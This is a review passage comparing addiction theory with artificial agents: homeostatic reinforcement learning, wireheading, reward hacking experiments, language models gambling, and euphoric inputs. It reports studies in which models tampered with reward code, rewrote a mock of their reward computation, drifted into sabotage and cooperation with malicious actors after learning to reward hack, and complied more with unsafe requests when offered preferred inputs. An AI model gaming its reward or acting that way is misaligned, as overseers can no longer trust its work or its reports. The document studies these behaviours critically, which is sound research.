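Homeostatic agents are closer to Koob and Le Moal's starting point, because their reward depends on how near their internal state is to a set point. In the original theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning, the internal state changed only when the agent acted, so an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that constantly uses up its resources and has to rest when it is tired. The agent senses only how far each internal variable is from its set point, and it has to learn how its body responds to each action. In simulations, it learned behavior that helped it survive.

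Later versions can learn from images and control continuous movement, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes one that works in a real robot. In one simulation, an agent learned to move its whole body without any reward for movement, because it had to move to reach food. Another version gave each need its own learner, and the learners competed to choose the next action. This helped the agent explore and adapt in a changing environment.

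An artificial agent's set points move with use only if a designer builds that in, as Keramati and colleagues did in their cocaine model.

### Damage that lasts

The nearest thing to allostatic load in artificial agents is lasting harm from their training history. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues reported that agents that relied too heavily on their earliest experience later learned the rest of their task worse than identical agents trained normally. Schulz and Scheuber describe this as a loss of ability that is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

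Schulz and Scheuber also ran an experiment with 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. In all 16 pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster. So two agents can receive equal amounts of reward and still differ in how fast they learn afterwards.

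Wolf and colleagues also found lasting harm. When they started each round from the previous round's model instead of the original one, a better reward model did not repair the damage from earlier rounds, and the judge's average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the model's answers becoming less varied, which left less for further training to work with.

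These deficits are only loosely like allostatic load. They last and come from the agent's history, but the agents were not regulating anything, so the damage cannot result from staying away from a normal level. Nikishin and colleagues' agents learned too much from too little experience. Schulz and Scheuber point out that this study tested no theory of a human disorder. They reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce a comparable state in them, and none fully met their standard for a model of a human process.

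### Hormetic alignment

Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) propose using the allostatic model to control AI systems by calculating how often they can safely repeat an action. In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, they cite Koob and Le Moal for the idea that repeating a pleasant experience too often can shift a person's hedonic set point. The published version, Henry and colleagues (2025), calls the method "hormetic alignment", after hormesis, in which something that helps in small doses is harmful in large ones. Their example is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI system that turns all matter into paperclips because its only task is to make them.

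The model treats each paperclip as a dose of a drug and simulates how people would feel about the result:

1. Each paperclip adds to an a-process, which then feeds a b-process that clears five times more slowly.
2. Two further equations convert these amounts into effects. The b-process needs a larger amount to have much effect, but its maximum effect is three times as large.
3. The value at any moment depends on the a-process effect minus the b-process effect.

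If the paperclips come slowly, most of the b-process from each one fades before the next arrives, and their total value is positive. If they come quickly, the b-process accumulates until additional paperclips lower the total value.

Henry and colleagues decided beforehand that the best rate for an office that needs about one paperclip an hour was 0.015 paperclips a minute, and that the best single batch was 5. They then adjusted one parameter, the amount at which the b-process reaches half its maximum effect, until the simulated value peaked there. The value became negative above about 0.025 paperclips a minute, or about 12 in a single batch. These limits followed from the shape of the curve, so they are not evidence about when paperclips become harmful.

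Henry and colleagues also didn't train an agent. They outline an algorithm in which an AI system would look up the limits for familiar actions and estimate them for new ones, but their results come only from simulated curves. Some parameter values produce no upper limit, and designers would have to exclude them. Setting real limits would also require data on how quickly people's emotional responses fade, and little of that data exists.

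A larger b-process gives a person more reason to take the next dose in Koob and Le Moal's theory, whereas in hormetic alignment it lowers the value of the next paperclip, so the AI system should stop making them.

This brake works only if the system takes later negative effects into account. Because the a-process is faster, a system that considered only the next hour would count most of a paperclip's benefit but little of its negative effect. Henry and colleagues recognize this danger and advise designers to put long-term welfare ahead of immediate gains.

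The simulated change is also temporary. In the 2024 version, the value returns to its starting level once the repetition stops. *The dark side of emotion* instead describes a lasting disturbance of reward and stress systems that continues to drive addiction. Henry and colleagues call an AI system "addicted" if it keeps repeating an action past the limit despite the harm. This definition is behavioral, and their model contains no craving or relief that would explain the repetition.

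### Matching the parts

The antireward system is the hardest part of the theory to match in an artificial agent. According to the glossary in *Impulsivity Derived From the Dark Side*, it limits reward when the reward system is too active. Wolf and colleagues limit reward by subtracting a penalty that increases as the language model moves away from its starting point. But the penalty doesn't depend on how much reward the model has earned, and no separate system becomes overactive.

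| Part of the theory | Nearest machine counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward set point | The set points of homeostatic agents | Use does not move them unless a designer builds that in |
| b-process | The simulated b-process in hormetic alignment | It discourages repetition |
| Antireward recruitment | None | A training penalty limits reward, but high reward does not activate it |
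| Withdrawal | The negative reward when food moves in Dubey and colleagues' experiments | It drives the agent away from the old source |
| Allostatic load | Lasting learning deficits | They are not the cost of staying away from a regulated level |

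## Wireheading and compulsive reward seeking in artificial agents

An agent can wirehead without any drift in its reward, baseline or goal. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau explained why in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using a thought experiment called the delusion box. The box sits between an agent and the world, and the agent can program the box to change anything the agent observes, including its reward. Suppose doing the task gives a reward of 0.6 per step, the box can show a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The total discounted reward is then 6 for doing the task forever and 10 for using the box forever, so an agent that maximizes reward uses the box.

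Ring and Orseau considered a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations, including its reward signal. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to fake its reward, and that a goal-seeking agent would use it to fake success if it judged success by its observations. An agent that seeks knowledge would avoid the box, since it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

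The agent in the box follows its objective well, but its designer chose the wrong one. People with an addiction, by contrast, often want to stop and can't. Compulsive reward seeking in an artificial agent would need a similar conflict, in which the agent keeps pursuing a reward while doing worse by its own stated or trained objective.

Popular comparisons tend to blur the difference between wireheading and reward hacking. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) likens human addiction to the behaviour of an agent that learned a boat-racing game in 2016. The agent earned points for items along the track and circled endlessly to collect them instead of finishing the race. The essay calls this wireheading, but it is reward hacking, because the agent did not tamper with the score counter. The essay also notes that a wireheading AI need not be in a stupor like a drug user, and might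 use all its abilities to protect its source of reward.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

Ring and Orseau's agent predicts how much reward each plan would bring and picks the one that would bring the most. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training on reward need not produce such an agent, because training strengthens whatever led to the reward. A robot that earned reward for tidying rooms may just learn to tidy rooms. If it never touched its reward counter during training, that behaviour was never strengthened.

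One reply is that an agent might come across the counter by accident, and training would then strengthen tampering. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) give another in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. The robot's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: reward depends on the room, or it depends on the number that reaches the counter. A capable planner would have reason to interfere with the counter to find out which is true. But this argument assumes that the agent plans to maximize reward, which Turner disputes.

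Experiments with language models give each side some support. Schulz and Scheuber describe a study in which Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks where they could get the reward without doing the work. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. So cheating can spread from a task to the reward itself, but the models did this rarely, which counts against a strong general drive for reward.

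*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews later results, including those of Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious actors after learning to reward hack. When the instructions permitted hacking, the models could still learn to hack, but the other bad behaviour did not follow. A desire for reward would not explain why permission made that difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training text to associate cheating with being a misaligned agent, and that permission breaks the association.

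In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) added a pattern associated with desperation to a model's internal activity, and its rate of reward hacking rose from 5% to 70%. Jhaveri and colleagues got a milder effect without directly changing a model's internal activity. Repeatedly rejecting answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B made it express more frustration and increased how often it consulted an answer key by 38 percentage points.

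These two results resemble relief craving because a bad state makes cheating more likely. But the experimenters caused the bad state, whereas in Koob and Le Moal's theory the reward seeking itself briefly relieves the bad state and also deepens it.

### Agents with a drug in their reward

The earliest experiment to look for addiction in an artificial agent used the video game Snake. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The snake dies if it hits a wall or itself, so the game gets harder as it grows. A healthy seed earned 20 points and made the snake one cell longer. A "drug" seed had a different effect in each of three conditions:

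- **Baseline:** the drug gave no points and no growth.
- **Small reward:** the drug gave 30 points and four cells of growth.
- **Large reward:** the drug gave 120 points and eight cells of growth.

Agents trained without a drug reward scored highest. Those in the other two conditions ate slightly more drugs than healthy seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may just have settled on a mediocre balanced strategy.

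They also derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour, which they define as choosing short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here k is the drug's reward divided by the healthy seed's, γ is the discount factor, n is the width of the board and L₀ is the snake's starting length. The large-reward condition does not satisfy this inequality, although Behzadan and colleagues say it does. With k = 6, γ = 0.9, an 8-by-8 board and a snake of starting length 4, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. To satisfy the inequality, k would have to exceed 55. A second condition requires the drug's growth in cells to exceed k, so a single drug would make the snake fill almost the whole board.

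The inequality is sufficient but not necessary for addictive behaviour, so the behaviour could still occur without it. The results don't clearly show such behaviour, though. Filling the board with large-reward drugs would earn about 900 points, compared with 1,200 for healthy seeds, but a snake that will die long before filling the board may do better by taking the quick 120 points.

Behzadan and colleagues based their analysis on Redish's model, but the drug in their game is an ordinary reward without the dopamine surge Redish described, so the agent can learn to predict its value. The agent's reward also did not change with drug use.

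Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a clearer effect by placing a drug tile opposite the goal in a small grid world. The tile gave a bonus on every visit, and the bonus never diminished. With 10 agents at each of four bonus sizes, agents spent an average of 2%, 0%, 50% and 76% of their time on the tile. Beyond a threshold, they abandoned the goal entirely. The agents showed a graded response to a drug-like reward, but they were still maximizing the reward they received, as in the delusion box.

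*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent designed to have a form of chronic pain, so finding food only raised its momentary well-being from a negative level to about zero. This led to a cycle of relief seeking that the paper compares to the use of painkillers and addictive substances. The agent also adapted faster than a normal one when its environment changed. Its deficit came from its design, whereas in the allostatic theory the deficit comes from drug use.

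### Language models at a losing slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) let six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each game started with $100, and the model could stop at any time. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so on average the model lost 10% of what it bet. With bets fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1% of games. When they could choose bets of $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72%.

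Larger bets could explain this, so Lee and colleagues compared a fixed condition, where the model always bet the maximum, with one where it could choose any bet up to the same maximum. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher with chosen bets, even though the average bet was smaller. These games used the longest prompt, which combined five additions such as an instruction to set a target. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either condition.

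A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, identified which freedom mattered:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

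When the model could change its bet after a loss, it kept playing a losing game and usually went bankrupt. This resembles loss chasing, one of the signs clinicians look for in problem gamblers.

In a separate investment game, asking models to set their own target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%, while telling them to maximize reward had no clear effect. By a strict count, the models also raised their targets during play in 25 to 37% of games with the target instruction, and almost never without it.

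A target that rises as a model plays looks a little like a rising reward set point, but it exists only in the text of the game, so a new conversation starts without it. The models' weights never changed, and the money was not a training reward. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for the pattern of behaviour, and say they are not claiming the models experience craving or withdrawal.

### Inputs that models prefer

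In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the inputs that language models prefer most. They define "functional wellbeing" by behaviour, such as a model's answer when asked which of two experiences made it happier, and leave open whether models feel anything. They adjusted the pixels of images to make a model prefer them as strongly as possible. These "euphorics" look like mere coloured noise to people, but the models describe kittens, smiling faces and gardens.

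*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026) describes a test of repeated choice in which a model had four unlabelled options and had to learn by trial and error what each one did. One option led to euphoric images. Random choice would pick it 25% of the time, but over 100 rounds, three models picked it 61%, 78% and 82% of the time.

These choices don't support the Center for AI Safety newsletter's description of "addiction-like behavior", or the "human-like levels of addiction" that Gioino (2026) describes in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*. Ren and colleagues built the images to win comparisons, so the test mainly shows that the preference carries over to trial-and-error choice. A person can order the same dish on four visits out of five without being addicted to it. A high rate of choice doesn't show whether the model needs more over time, or whether other images have become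 less attractive to it.

Euphorics also made models more likely to comply with unsafe requests when the reward was more exposure to euphorics, though the increase was usually below 5 percentage points. This is closer to compulsion, since the models' training discourages such compliance.

Critics doubt that the measures capture anything like pleasure. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that a model's apparent feelings may belong to a character it is playing. Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?* that Ren and colleagues put transcripts of conversations into a model's input as if it had taken part in them, then asked which one made it happier. Williams argues that methods like this can't separate pleasure from preference, value judgement or role-play.

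Ren and colleagues' best defence is that they optimized only the choices, yet the models' happiness ratings also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. This suggests the measures share a cause, but that cause could be that the models recognize kittens and smiling faces and have learned from text that people find these pleasant.

### What would count as evidence

Schulz and Scheuber set out three requirements for treating a machine's state as a model of a human disorder. Researchers must compare the machine with an identical copy without the same history. They must rule out other explanations, above all that the machine is imitating its training text. They must also test their preferred theory against its rivals in an experiment where the theories predict different results.

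To check for imitation, Schulz and Scheuber propose asking language models from other developers to forecast the result. If the forecasts are right, researchers cannot use the experiment to distinguish a real state from a continuation of familiar text. When the change is in the weights, a forecast is not suitable, but researchers can instead describe the training to a copy of the model that has not undergone it and see whether the copy behaves the same way.

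The audit covered 43 studies, of which 11 fully met the requirement for a comparison and 25 partly met it. No study of a machine trained on text had ruled out imitation with either test. Three studies compared rival theories, none conclusively. Two language models rated the studies, and no human has checked their ratings.

Schulz and Scheuber consider the slot-machine study the closest in its field to animal research, but they criticize its prompts. Half of the prompts included a hint that the machine might have hidden patterns, which suggests the belief that the study was designed to detect. Reasoning that showed an illusion of control was most common with those prompts. This criticism affects the findings about reasoning more than those about bankruptcy, because the instructions to set a target or maximize reward raised bankruptcy more than the hint did.

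Lee and colleagues tested one kind of imitation by putting a sample game in the prompt, with a player who either bet cautiously or raised the stakes. The sample clearly mattered in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, where bankruptcy was 21% after the cautious game and 52% after the game with rising stakes. They conclude that imitation explains little of the effect. But this only rules out copying from the prompt. A model trained on many stories about gamblers may imitate them without an example in the prompt.

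Agents never trained on text, such as the Snake players, avoid this problem. But the experimenters wrote the drug into the reward function, so explaining why the agents seek it doesn't require a theory of addiction.

### A test for an allostatic change

A better test would start with identical copies of an agent that has no built-in set point and has learned some ordinary tasks. One copy would get long access to an easy reward in repeated sessions, and another would get short access, as in Ahmed and Koob's rat experiments. A third would spend the same number of training steps on ordinary tasks, because long training can impair later learning by itself. The experimenters would then remove the easy reward and measure four things:

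| Measure | Allostatic theory | Incentive sensitization | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from ordinary rewards | Impaired after long access | Need not be impaired | Unchanged once expectations adjust |
| Escalation across sessions | Follows a weaker response to ordinary rewards | Follows a stronger response to cues | Stops once the agent has learned the best strategy |
| Recovery after removal | The impairment fades slowly | The response to cues lasts | Seeking fades as the agent learns that the reward is gone |
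| Relapse | Fewer ordinary rewards can trigger it, even without a cue | Cues trigger it, especially where the agent used the reward | Happens only if something still predicts the reward |

The negative prediction errors that follow the removal could look like withdrawal, so the experimenters should wait until the errors return to about zero before testing how the agent learns from ordinary rewards.

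Even a lasting impairment would not show that the agent was seeking relief. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a test for relief seeking in which researchers alter a language model's internal activity to induce a pain-like state, then give the model a button that is supposed to end it. They check whether the model stops pressing after real relief but continues when the button does nothing. To test the allostatic theory, the bad state would instead have to come from the agent's own history of easy reward. If researchers could then remove that state by other means, the theory predicts that the agent would seek the easy reward less, while incentive sensitization predicts that a cue would still trigger the seeking.

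None of the 43 studies in Schulz and Scheuber's audit ran such a test. The three that compared rival theories dealt with psychosis, depression and learned helplessness. Prasad's experiment comes closest because it tested what happened after the drug bonus was removed. The addiction-like behaviour went away, but agents that had learned to avoid a threat kept avoiding it after it was gone, until they underwent gradual exposure. A likely reason is that agents learn that the drug bonus is gone when they return to the tile, but cannot learn that a threat is gone while they stay away from it. The recovery fits ordinary learning, but Prasad mainly measured time on the drug tile, which does not show whether the agents had become less responsive to other rewards.
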